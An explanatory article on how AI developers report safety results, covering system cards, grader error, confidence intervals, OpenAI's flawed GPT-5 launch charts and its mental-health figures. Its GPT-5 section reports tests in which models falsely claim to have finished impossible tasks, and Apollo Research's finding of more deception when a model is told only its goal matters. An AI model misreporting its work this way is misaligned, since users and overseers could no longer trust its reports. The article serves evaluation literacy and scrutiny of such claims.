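# How accurately AI companies present their safety results to the public

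## What a safety claim is and how it can mislead

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can give dangerous instructions, encourage a person in crisis, or take actions on a computer that nobody asked for. Their developers test for such behaviour before release and publish some of the results. A safety claim is a developer's public statement that a model, a safeguard or the company's own conduct is safe to some stated or implied degree. Many safety claims are percentages, but others are only a word or two. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own misbehaviour as "low", which the company had earlier rated as "very low".

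Legislators, customers and journalists rely on such statements because they can rarely repeat the tests. Anthropic says in that document that its own staff ran most of the tests reported there.

### System cards and safety frameworks

Most safety figures appear in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Some companies, including Google, call it a model card, an older term that comes from a much more modest proposal. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) asked developers to release a record of one to two pages with every model. The researchers, most of them at Google, presented the paper at a conference in January 2019. They had small, single-purpose systems in mind, and their two sample cards covered a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. They worried most about averages,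 because a single accuracy figure would hide the fact that commercial face-recognition systems had made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people. They therefore wanted developers to report results for each group separately, along with the model's intended uses, test data and known limits.

Meta used the newer name, "system card," early on. Its *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) describes a prototype card for the ranking of posts on Instagram. Meta explains that a product combines several models with other software, so a card for one model leaves out most of the product. According to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), OpenAI's card for GPT-4 then helped establish the present form. In this form, the developer describes a model and also argues for releasing it. The cards have grown longer as their purpose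 has expanded. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 ran to 124 pages, and its card for Claude Fable 5 ran to 319. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each new card at length, admitted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card* that he skipped parts of the 319-page card.

In the safety framework behind the card, a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The first framework dates from September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares the twelve that existed by late 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must add protections. Only seven dealt with elicitation, the effort to get a model to show all it can do in a test, although too little elicitation can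 make a dangerous model look harmless. A California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Testing methods remain unsettled. NIST, the US standards institute, described consistent practices for valid and transparent evaluation as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments by March 2026 on draft guidance.

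### An invented result, from prompts to slide

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its new model helps with harmful requests. Its staff write 500 prompts, each a single message in English that openly asks for something harmful, such as a forged prescription. The test leaves out people who write in Hindi, people who disguise their purpose, and people who work towards it over twenty messages. Results can be much worse in these longer conversations. In Anthropic's child-safety tests of Fable 5.1, run without the instructions the company adds in its own app, the model responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single harmful messages but behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 84% of longer conversations. The two tests use different prompts and marking schemes, so length alone may not explain the gap, but nobody could have predicted the lower figure from the higher one.

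A grader, either a person or a model, then decides whether each response counts as a failure. In the invented test, the grader is another language model, and it flags ten of the 500 responses. Such graders miss some failures and raise some false alarms, and they may make these errors more often for one model than for another. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 tended to refuse an explicit request and then continue into related practical detail. The company's grading, which it calls deliberately conservative, counted many of these responses as failures even when they discouraged the harm, while a more lenient grader would have passed them.

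Suppose the invented model also does this. It fails 16 times, but the grader accepts six of those responses because they open with a refusal. Last year's model failed 22 times, and the grader missed two of those failures. The true failure rate then falls from 4.4% to 3.2%, a drop of a little over a quarter, while the recorded rate falls from 4.0% to 2.0%, a drop of half.

Grading errors can also make a developer's results look worse than they are. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) describes a grader that recognises 90% of good responses from an old version but only 87% from a new one, and wrongly passes 5% of bad responses from either. A real improvement of two percentage points then appears as a loss of a quarter of a point. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction based on the grader's error rates. In the invented case, which has no false alarms,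 the correction divides the recorded 2.0% by the share of failures the grader caught, ten in sixteen, to get 3.2%. A reader can do this only if the developer has measured and published those error rates.

Reporting ten failures as "2.0%" doesn't show what they were. Nine might be trivial and one a usable recipe, or all ten might concern the same drug. The rate also applies to only one set-up of the model. Anthropic reports a harmless response rate for Fable 5.1 of 94.67% when programmers access it directly, without added instructions, and 99.53% in the company's app. The failure rate with direct access (5.33%) is therefore more than eleven times as high as in the app (0.47%), although the underlying model is the same.

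A failure rate of 2.0% means little without a baseline, such as an earlier model, a rival or a human group. The invented developer could use either of two earlier models. Last year's model failed 20 times in 500 (4.0%), and the model now on sale failed eight times (1.6%). The new model's failure rate is half that of last year's model but higher than that of the model now on sale.

The system card prints all three rates in a table on page 140, with a note on the prompts and the grader. The company does not publish the prompts or responses. Its blog post uses the older baseline and says the new model "cuts harmful responses by half". This is a relative reduction, the fall in a failure rate as a share of its old level, and it doesn't show how high the rate was to begin with. A fall from 10% to 5% means 50 fewer failures in every 1,000 such requests, and a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% means one fewer,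 yet both are reductions of 50%. On the launch slide, the claim is shortened to "twice as safe" above two bars. The slide leaves out the 500 prompts, the language, the grader and the model now on sale, so a result about one kind of request is presented as a statement about the whole model.

Condensed summaries are necessary for people who will never read 200 pages, and Anthropic (2026) publishes them for its cards. However, Meta warned in 2022 that adding or deleting a single word can invalidate a technical explanation, and Samadi observes that readers may remember a risk label but forget the threshold and test design behind it.

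### How much 500 prompts can settle

Had the developer's staff written a different 500 prompts of the same kind, the new model might have failed seven times, or fourteen. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual calculation for test results: treat the prompts as a random draw from a much larger stock, and for a rate *p* on *n* prompts compute the standard error

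√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured rate to 1.96 above it. If the developer repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate for that stock of prompts.

| Invented model | Failures in 500 | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 20 | 4.0% | 2.3% to 5.7% |
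| Model now on sale | 8 | 1.6% | 0.5% to 2.7% |
| New model | 10 | 2.0% | 0.8% to 3.2% |

A regression is a safety measure on which a new model does worse than an older one. A critic who called the rise from 1.6% to 2.0% a regression would be mistaking noise for a real change. The evidence for the celebrated halving is also weak. The standard error of a difference between two separate tests is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which puts the two-point fall somewhere between −0.1 and 4.1 points, a range that just includes zero.

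However, all three models answered the same prompts, and Miller recommends comparing them prompt by prompt in that case because some prompts are harder for every model. If last year's model also failed seven of the ten prompts that the new model failed, the interval narrows to between 0.4 and 3.6 points, and the improvement looks real. Only the developer has the data needed to decide between these two readings. Related prompts widen the interval again, because 500 prompts made from 50 scenarios, each worded ten ways, carry less information than 500 independent prompts. On one reading test of actual Anthropic models, Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error.

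The interval measures only random sampling error, so it doesn't account for a bad choice of prompts or a lax grader.

The formula doesn't work when a model never fails, because a failure rate of zero gives a standard error of zero. Suppose a model passes 100 tests out of 100. If its true failure rate were 3%, its chance of passing them all would be 0.97^100, or about 4.8%. The usual standard rules out any failure rate that would give a perfect result less than 5% of the time, so the upper limit is just under 3%. Surgeons have long used a shortcut for this limit. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who boasted of operations without complications that after zero events in *n* cases, the upper 95% limit is 3/*n*, for *n* above 30. Zero failures in 100 tests is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 3%,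 or 30,000 failures in a million such requests. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure.

Anthropic's September 2026 card gives several child-safety scores of 100% without a margin of error, but includes one for neighbouring scores just below 100%. A reader could easily think the 100% scores are more certain. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, also raises the question of how thoroughly anyone looked, which the 3/*n* rule cannot answer. For a language model, that means asking about elicitation and the grader.

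### Four faults

A safety claim can go wrong in four ways, and the invented result has room for all of them.

The figure in a safety claim may be wrong, for example because somebody copied 2.0% as 0.2% or put one model's result under another's name. Such mistakes are common in long documents written to meet a launch date. Anthropic removed a quotation from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview one day after publication because a different model had produced it.

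A correct figure can be presented in a misleading way. The claim "cuts harmful responses by half" can be accurate but leave out that the rate was already low. Charts can also mislead, as OpenAI's slides at the GPT-5 launch did.

Companies may leave out unfavourable results, like the 1.6% that was left out of the blog post. Lawrence Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), described the same pattern in capability scores: OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard tests that Anthropic had used for its rival model. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse on the other four, but outsiders usually can't tell why results are missing. Companies may also leave out whole subjects. Across 100 model cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found technical categories in more than 90% and safety-critical ones often in fewer than half, though OpenAI and Anthropic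 were among the most thorough of the large developers.

The conclusion may also not follow from the figure. The claim "twice as safe" would be unsupported even if every number behind it were exact and complete, because the developer tested only one kind of request.

None of the four requires an intention to deceive. The person who made the slide may never have opened the system card. Chan, who harshly criticizes company announcements, still holds that exaggerated claims need not be deliberate, and that the headlines mislead while specific statements about test scores are almost always correct. Outsiders often can't tell carelessness from deceit, because they rarely see the drafts and internal messages that could settle the matter. Even a series of errors that all favor the company is weaker evidence of deceit than it seems, since people check disappointing numbers more carefully than pleasing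 ones.

### Stanford's three questions

*Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University policy brief (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), proposes three questions for judging whether a conclusion follows from a test: what exactly is the claim, what did the developer test, and do the two match? The brief first separates things that can be measured directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from abstractions such as intelligence. Its worked example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It largely fails to support the claim that the model reasons like a graduate, because the test doesn't cover reasoning outside those three sciences. The brief concentrates on claims about ability but says the method also fits claims about risk.

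Applied to the slide, the questions turn up a mismatch at once. The claim is that the new model is twice as safe, and safety is an abstraction. The test measured how often a grader flagged responses to 500 blunt requests in English. To judge the match, Salaudeen and colleagues would have a reader consider five kinds of validity:

- Content: does the test cover the relevant cases? It has no long conversations and no disguised requests.
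- Criterion: do the results agree with an accepted standard? The developer could compare the grader's verdicts with those of human experts, and has not.
- Construct: does the test measure the thing it is supposed to measure? A grader that accepts any response opening with a refusal measures manners as well as harm.
- External: does the result carry over to other settings? The developer tested one set-up, and Fable 5.1 shows how much that can matter.
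- Consequential: what will people do with the result? A school that buys the model on the strength of the slide may drop precautions that it still needs.

The evidence would support the more detailed claim that an automated grader flagged 2.0% of the new model's responses to 500 single-message harmful requests in English, compared with 4.0% for last year's model and 1.6% for the model now on sale, with margins of error of one to two percentage points. Even this claim relies on the grader's accuracy, and somebody would have to read the responses to find the six failures it missed.

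## The charts at the GPT-5 launch

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in a livestream. The presenters used bar charts to compare it with two earlier OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o, and on two of the slides the bars did not match the numbers printed on them. FlowingData, a site about data graphics, lists a chart of coding scores at 5:00 in the recording and a chart of deception rates at 30:30. OpenAI admitted both mistakes and published corrected charts, which show what went wrong on each slide and that only one of the mistakes helped the company.

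### The deception chart

OpenAI was measuring a kind of dishonesty in which a model claims to have finished a task when it hasn't. Models may learn to do this because developers reward them in training for finishing tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the livestream, the company tested for this with impossible coding tasks and with questions about images it had removed from the prompt.

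The slide had a pair of bars for each test. When images were missing, o3 gave confident answers 86.7% of the time and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time, and the bars were in proportion. On the coding tasks, the labels showed deception rates of 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, but GPT-5's bar was much shorter. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* puts o3's bar at roughly three times the height of GPT-5's.

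If 50.0% had been the true rate, the two bars should have been almost level, with GPT-5's slightly taller. In the chart OpenAI later posted on its website, GPT-5's rate is 16.5%. That figure fits the bars on the slide, since 47.4 is 2.9 times 16.5, so the mistake must have been in the label.

It is unlikely that the bar was the real mistake and that OpenAI later chose the figure of 16.5% to match it. The other pair of bars on the slide was correct, and an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, had found a difference in the same direction. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes pre-release tests in which GPT-5 behaved deceptively less often than o3. Apollo used its own scenarios, such as one in which the model could submit false measurements to an auditor, so its results support the direction of the difference in the corrected chart but not the exact figure. To check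 that figure, an outsider would need OpenAI's coding tasks and the models' responses to them.

The wrong label made GPT-5 look worse than it was. It implied that the model deceived users slightly more often than o3, when its rate on this test was about a third of o3's. The bars gave the right impression at a glance. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch* mistakenly reports that the charts made the model look better at avoiding deception than it was. The mistake is easy to make, because the bar looks too short to anyone who takes the 50.0% as correct.

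Viewers noticed the problem only because the label and the bar disagreed. If the slide's author had also drawn the bar at 50.0%, the chart would have looked like an honest report of an awkward result. A mistake in the company's favour would have been just as hard to spot if the label and the bar had matched.

The corrected figure is one of several deception rates that OpenAI reports for GPT-5. In conversations representative of real use, the rate was 4.8% for o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5.

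| Setting | o3 | GPT-5 | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about missing images | 86.7% | 9% | 90% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47.4% | 16.5% | 65% |
| Conversations representative of production traffic | 4.8% | 2.1% | 56% |

These results are consistent with the company's claim that GPT-5 is less deceptive than o3 "across the board". But no single deception rate describes the model, since its rate on the coding tasks is almost eight times its rate in ordinary conversations. Apollo Research also found that GPT-5 deceived considerably more often when instructed that nothing mattered except its goal.

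### The coding chart and the lie factor

The coding chart gave scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), posted on the day of the launch, describes a single bar for GPT-5, divided into two parts. The lower part shows its score of 52.8% without "thinking", the extended reasoning the model can do before it answers. Thinking adds 22.1 percentage points, for a total of 74.9%. The other bars show o3 at 69.1% and GPT-4o at 30.8%.

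In the livestream, the bars for o3 and GPT-4o were the same height, although o3's score was more than twice GPT-4o's. The part of GPT-5's bar that represented 52.8% was taller than o3's bar, which represented 69.1%. Landymore, in *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors*, describes it as nearly twice as tall.

That description helps to identify which bar was wrong. If GPT-5's bar was drawn to scale, the equal bars for o3 (69.1%) and GPT-4o (30.8%) were too short for 69.1%, because both were shorter than the 52.8% part of GPT-5's bar. If both were drawn at the correct height for 30.8%, the 52.8% part would have been 1.7 times as tall as o3's bar, which is close to what Landymore saw. The simplest explanation is that o3's bar was drawn at GPT-4o's height.

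Edward Tufte, a statistician who writes about the design of graphics, proposed a measure for distortions of this kind, which he called the lie factor:

lie factor = (size of the effect shown in the graphic) ÷ (size of the effect in the data)

Both effects are percentage changes. A chart with a lie factor of 1 shows a difference at its true size, and one with a lie factor of 2 makes it look twice as large. The term does not imply an intent to deceive.

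GPT-5's score of 74.9% was 8.4% higher than o3's score of 69.1%. If o3's bar was drawn at the height for 30.8%, GPT-5's bar was 143% taller than o3's. Dividing 143 by 8.4 gives a lie factor of about 17. The factor depends on the height of o3's bar, and would be about 20 if, for example, the 52.8% part of GPT-5's bar was 1.9 times as tall as o3's bar.

The same chart distorted the other comparisons in different ways:

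| Comparison | Change in score | Change in bar height | Lie factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| From o3 to GPT-5 with thinking | +8.4% | +143% | 17 |
| From o3 to GPT-5 without thinking | −24% | +71% | −3 |
| From GPT-4o to o3 | +124% | 0% | 0 |

A negative factor means that the chart reversed the order of the results. GPT-5 without thinking did worse than o3, but its part of the bar was taller. A factor of zero means that the chart showed different results as equal, which hid the large improvement OpenAI had already made between GPT-4o and o3. The coding chart therefore made GPT-5 look better compared with o3, an older OpenAI model, than the results justified.

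Much more ordinary charts can have higher lie factors. Correll, Bertini and Franconeri (2019), in *Truncating the Y-Axis*, reproduce a Fox News chart of tax rates in which one rate is 1.13 times the other but has a bar six times as tall. That is a lie factor of about 38. Every bar in such a chart can be correct according to its axis, because the distortion comes from starting the axis above zero. If the axis starts at *s* and the older score is *b*, the lie factor works out at

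*b* / (*b* − *s*).

Starting the axis at 50% would exaggerate GPT-5's relative lead over o3, which scored 69.1%, by a factor of 3.6, and starting it at 65% would exaggerate the lead by a factor of about 17. OpenAI could have produced the same exaggeration as its launch chart with correctly drawn bars and a cut-off axis, and far fewer people would have mocked the chart.

The corrected chart still doesn't show how uncertain GPT-5's lead over o3 is. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 problems, and the text of its blog post gives no margin of error for the scores. The usual calculation for two independent samples gives the 5.8-point lead a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 11.5 points, which barely excludes zero. Comparing the two models problem by problem would probably narrow the interval.

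The 23 missing problems also caused an argument, because GPT-5's score of 74.9% was just above the 74.5% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. PC Gamer reports that observers including Elon Musk asked whether OpenAI had dropped problems that its model failed. OpenAI says the 477 problems it used are a fixed set that it has validated on its own infrastructure. GPT-5 would have scored about 71% on the full test if it had failed all 23 missing problems and about 76% if it had solved them all, so the omission could have decided which model came out ahead. But the 0.4-point lead was too small to mean much, since the margin of error on the difference was more than five points. Wildeford notes in *GPT-5* that GPT-5 scored below Claude Opus 4.1 when the research organisation Epoch AI measured the scores independently.

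### OpenAI's explanation and its corrections

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the charts a "mega chart screwup" on X. According to Tech.co, he wrote on Reddit that "the numbers here were accurate but we screwed up the bar charts", and that on another slide the numbers were wrong. This matches the reconstruction, in which the coding slide had a wrong bar but correct labels, while the error on the deception slide was in a label and not in the bars. He blamed tired people working late and said a lot comes together in the last hours before a livestream.

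Several journalists guessed that GPT-5 had made the charts, but Altman attributed the mistakes to human error, and nothing about the slides contradicts him. Deliberate deception is also unlikely, because the slides made GPT-5 look worse by wrongly showing that it deceives users more often than its predecessor.

It is more likely that nobody compared the finished slides with the data than that staff checked only the disappointing numbers, which is the more common pattern. The 50.0% on the slide about honesty was disappointing, and it still reached the audience. This explanation is less sinister but still worrying, because the company asks the public to rely on its safety figures and checking two slides would have taken minutes.

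OpenAI quickly corrected the charts on its website. Kellogg said on the day of the launch that the company had already fixed the coding chart. Accounts differ on whether the blog post ever contained the faulty versions. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*, Altman described the blog post and the system card as accurate, whereas Tech.co reports that OpenAI edited the post to fix the charts. The mistakes had been most visible in the livestream, and Landymore and PC Gamer both found the original charts, with the wrong bars and label, still in the recording. PC Gamer found them there at least four days after the launch.

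### What experiments show about misleading bars

The coding chart showed the correct scores, but its bars were out of proportion to them. The closest evidence on whether this misled anyone comes from experiments on cut-off axes, which create the same mismatch. Such axes are common. *Is this chart lying to me?* (2025), a study of how to detect misleading charts automatically, includes them among twelve misleading designs that occur regularly in published charts.

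In 2015 Pandey and colleagues found that people rated differences between bars as larger when the axis did not start at zero. Correll and colleagues point out that this experiment used single pairs of charts, one deceptive and one not. They extended it to a wider range of designs in three online experiments with members of the public.

In the first experiment, 40 people each saw 48 bar and line charts with axes starting at 0, 25 or 50%, and rated on a five-point scale how different the values were or how quickly they were changing. Starting the axis at 25% instead of zero raised the average rating by 0.36 points, and starting it at 50% raised it further. Results were similar for bar and line charts, although many chart design guides exempt line charts from the rule about starting at zero. Most participants understood cut-off axes, with 78% correctly answering the question about one in a graph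 literacy test, and 45% mentioned the altered axes in their written comments.

Designers often mark a cut-off axis with a visible break. Correll and colleagues tested whether this helps by showing 32 people ordinary cut-off bars, bars with a break drawn through them, and bars that faded out at the bottom. The ratings did not differ significantly between the three designs, but the result was borderline (p = 0.05), and with so few participants the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

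In a follow-up experiment, 25 people typed in the values of the first and last bars before giving a rating. This would have removed the effect if people had simply been ignoring the axis. Participants estimated the change between the bars about as accurately on cut-off charts as on complete ones, but they still rated it as larger on the cut-off charts. A viewer who read 74.9% and 69.1% on OpenAI's slide may therefore still have come away with an exaggerated sense of the difference.

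Warning readers about cut-off bar charts doesn't reliably stop the charts from misleading them. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) reports five studies in which 83.5% of participants saw larger differences when the bar charts were cut off. The effect persisted after the researchers taught people about it, and a participant's graph literacy did not predict its size. PhD students were also susceptible, though without a warning about the axes, those in quantitative fields were slightly less so than those in the humanities.

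Those students are the closest these experiments come to expert readers, but they are only loosely comparable. A specialist who reads system cards for a living knows what a five-point gain on SWE-bench means and may pay little attention to the height of the bars. Correll and colleagues deliberately used charts with almost no context, and they expect people in different fields to have their own sense of how large a difference must be to matter.

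A chart can also strengthen people's impression of a difference without leading them to a wrong answer or changing their opinion. Long and Kay (2024) tested how accurately people judge bars and found that a cut-off axis did not impair comparisons of two bars' lengths, although some kinds of cut very probably impaired judgments of relative growth. In *Misleading graphs in context*, Driessen, Vos and colleagues tested how a cut-off line chart shown in context affects people's interpretations and opinions. The chart misled people less than the researchers had expected. There is thus much firmer evidence that misleading bars change what people feel about a difference while looking at it than that they change what people believe a week later.

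Whether misleading charts leave lasting beliefs matters for OpenAI's correction. *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations* (2026) summarises earlier research suggesting that warnings and fact checks have difficulty countering a misleading chart once it has spread, and that the first impression remains mostly intact even when the chart attracts many rebuttals. OpenAI's coding chart may be an exception, because people shared it as a joke about its obvious mistake, a bar for 52.8% that was much taller than the one for 69.1%. The experiments apply more directly to charts that mislead less obviously, such as one whose axis starts at 65%.

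Not every chart needs to start at zero. Correll and colleagues reject a rule requiring it, because no neutral standard determines how large a difference should look. Their example is a global temperature chart published by the magazine *National Review*. Its axis starts at zero degrees Fahrenheit, which flattens decades of warming into an almost level line.

Charts of safety scores close to 100% can have the same problem. On an axis from 0 to 100%, the bar for Claude Fable 5.1's harmless response rate in Anthropic's app (99.53%) would be only 5% taller than the bar for direct access (94.67%), which would hide the elevenfold difference in failures. Starting the axis above zero would make the gap visible, but its apparent size would depend on the starting point the designer chose. It would be better to plot the failure rates on an axis that starts at zero, so that one bar is eleven times as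 tall as the other.

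## OpenAI's figures on mental health conversations

Readers need a footnote, an addendum and some arithmetic to work out what OpenAI's most prominent safety claim of that autumn means. The claim has no mistakes like those on the GPT-5 slides, which anyone could see by comparing a bar with its label.

In 2025, news outlets reported on people whose delusions began or worsened while they were using ChatGPT. On 3 October OpenAI updated the chatbot's default model, GPT-5 Instant, to respond better to people in distress. It announced the results on 27 October in a blog post, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). According to the subtitle, the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts, "reducing responses that fall short of our desired behavior by 65-80%". The test scores are in a short companion document, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

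The range of 65–80% is the spread between OpenAI's estimates for three subjects, not a margin of error. The company estimates a reduction of 65% for conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance, an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. It gives no margin of error for any of the three.

### Three results for psychosis and mania

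For psychosis and mania, OpenAI measured the improvement in three ways and got three very different answers.

| Measurement | Baseline | Conversations | Grader | Failure rate, old and new | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New test set | GPT-5 of 15 August | More than 1,000 chosen for difficulty | A language model | 72.7% and 7.4% | 90% |
| Production traffic | GPT-5 of 15 August | Challenging conversations with real users | Not stated | Not published | 65% |
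| Clinicians' review | GPT-4o | Challenging conversations (677 responses) | Psychiatrists and psychologists | Not published | 39% |

The blog post describes the first result as a rise from 27% to 92% in the share of responses "compliant with our desired behaviors". The addendum gives the same scores to one more decimal place, but there a response passes if the grading model does not find it to be disallowed under OpenAI's policy. The blog post's wording implies a higher standard, since a response can break no rule and still be a poor answer to somebody in a manic episode.

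The headline figures come from production traffic, and their baseline is the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August, which OpenAI names only in a footnote. The clinicians' baseline was GPT-4o, the model GPT-5 had replaced. The clinicians' 677 responses, the 630 about suicide and the 507 about emotional reliance add up to 1,814, which matches the "more than 1,800 model responses" that OpenAI says the clinicians reviewed.

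The 65% and the 39% can't be combined to compare the August model with GPT-4o, because the conversations and the graders were different. If both figures held for the same conversations, the October model would fail 35 times for every 100 failures of the August model and 61 times for every 100 of GPT-4o's. The August model would then have failed about 1.7 times as often as GPT-4o, so the launch of GPT-5 would have made ChatGPT considerably worse at this task. OpenAI could have directly answered whether it did. It says that the clinicians compared the new model with "previous models", in the plural, but publishes only the comparison with GPT-4o.

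To its credit, OpenAI did not choose its most flattering number for the headline, and it published the 39% figure a few lines below the 65% figure.

### A test made from old failures

The 90% figure is the least informative of the three because of how OpenAI chose the prompts. OpenAI explains in the addendum that it built the new test sets "around cases in which our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses". This helps engineers, who can hardly tell whether a new version is better if the current one already passes 99% of a test. But it also biases the test against the models whose failures went into it.

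If two models are given the same 1,000 prompts and each fails a different 100, both have a failure rate of 10%, and neither is safer than the other. If a developer then builds a test from the 100 prompts the first model failed, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 100%. The second model would still score 100% if it had failed 300 of the other 900 prompts, which would be three times the first model's failure rate. With 100 failures each, a test built from both models' failures would give each of them 50%.

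*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) made the same point about academic test sets that people had filled with one model's errors. A model that makes any errors will score zero on a test made up only of those errors, so Bowman called absolute scores on such tests "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". Bowman was objecting to critics who used these low scores as evidence that language models could not understand negation or numbers. OpenAI's 27% has the same weakness. It does not show that the August model mishandled 73% of conversations about psychosis, and OpenAI twice warns that its error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

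Removing easy questions from a test can also distort comparisons between models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 language models, one at a time, to remove the easy questions from four standard tests. Every model scored lower on the remaining questions, and on one test scores of 80–90% fell to 45% or less after filtering with a strong model. The ranking of the models depended on which one had done the filtering, and a model did especially badly if it shared its origins with the filtering model.

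The size of the handicap depends on how many models supplied the failures. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) studied benchmarks that keep a question only if few models on a panel can solve it. Li proved that counting a panel member's own results in the selection can never raise its score on the questions kept. On a set of coding tasks, being on the panel lowered a model's score by 4.07 percentage points when the panel had eight members and by 0.39 points when it had 96. About a third of the penalty remained when Li scored the same models on answers not used in the selection. OpenAI mentions "existing models" without naming them or saying how many there were, so an outsider can't estimate how much the selection lowered the August model's score.

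Some of the improvement must be real, because the August model still failed 73% of the prompts when OpenAI ran it on the finished test. If its original failures had been bad luck, it would have passed most of them, since a model that fails one time in ten at random will pass about 90% of its past failures on a second attempt. The October model handled most of these persistent failures correctly, but the test cannot detect any new failures it may have on other prompts.

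The older test sets in the addendum provide a rough check. OpenAI also made them from difficult cases, but it did so before the August model came out, so they were not aimed at that model in particular.

| Test set | August failures | October failures | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 72.7% | 7.4% | −90% |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 49.3% | 2.4% | −95% |
| Self-harm, intent (older) | 12.6% | 6.7% | −47% |
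| Self-harm, instructions (older) | 19.5% | 11.0% | −44% |
| Extremism (older) | 6.7% | 7.5% | +12% |

On the eleven older sets, the results range from the slight regression on extremism to a fall of 58%, compared with falls of 90% and 95% on the two new ones. Selection probably explains part of the gap. Another part may be that OpenAI had worked hardest on the two new subjects. It had also written detailed guides to good and bad responses, which it used both to train the model and to track its performance. A model trained to meet a written standard should do well when graded by that standard, even if psychiatrists would rate its responses lower.

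The addendum also reports some worse results that the blog post leaves out. On SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of hallucination, or invented answers, rose from 49% to 52%. By the usual formula for independent samples, the rise in hallucination has a 95% interval of about 1 to 5 points and is probably real, while the fall in accuracy could be noise. Scores also fell by half a point or less in two of the six categories of image tests, which OpenAI lists in the PDF version. These results don't undermine the claim about mental health, but a slight rise in false answers is a relevant side effect when some of the model's users are losing touch with reality.

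### Sixty-five per cent of an unknown number

Production traffic is the best place to look for an improvement because it consists of users' actual conversations. OpenAI published only the relative reduction for this traffic.

The missing failure rate matters a great deal at ChatGPT's scale. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* multiplies this by 800 million users to get 560,000 people a week. If each of them had one conversation that tested the model, a failure rate of 10% before the update would mean 56,000 poor responses a week, and the 19,600 remaining after it would still be a public health problem. If the rate had been 0.1%, poor responses would have fallen from 560 a week to 196, which would be a considerable achievement.

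Caution about absolute rates is legitimate because the conversations being measured are so rare. According to OpenAI, only about one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught all of these but wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 1,000 would flag about 1,100 messages in every million, of which only 100 would be real cases. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote and warns that its estimates of how common such conversations are "may change materially". False alarms lower the measured failure rate, because a chatbot seldom mishandles an ordinary message. They affect the relative reduction much less, because they lower the old and new rates by a similar proportion.

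The relative figure compares August and October rates that come from different conversations, so any change over those weeks in who was using ChatGPT, or in what the detector flagged, would affect the result. OpenAI had also expanded access to crisis hotlines and begun sending some sensitive conversations to safer models, and it attributes the 65% reduction for suicide and self-harm to "additional safeguards" as well as to the new model. It counts as a failure any response that does "not fully comply" with the desired behaviour. That can include both leaving out a hotline number and endorsing somebody's delusion, and OpenAI doesn't say how much each kind of failure fell.

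Medical researchers have studied for decades how people interpret a relative reduction reported without its baseline. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking* describes an experiment that asked general practitioners whether they would take a drug to prevent death from heart disease. Among those told it would reduce their risk over ten years by 50%, 68% said yes, compared with only 18% of other doctors, who were told it would raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, which is the same effect. The second version also described surviving rather than dying, so the gap is not due to the relative figure alone. However, systematic reviews cited in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* also find that people see a larger effect, and choose treatment more often, when they read a relative reduction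 rather than an absolute one.

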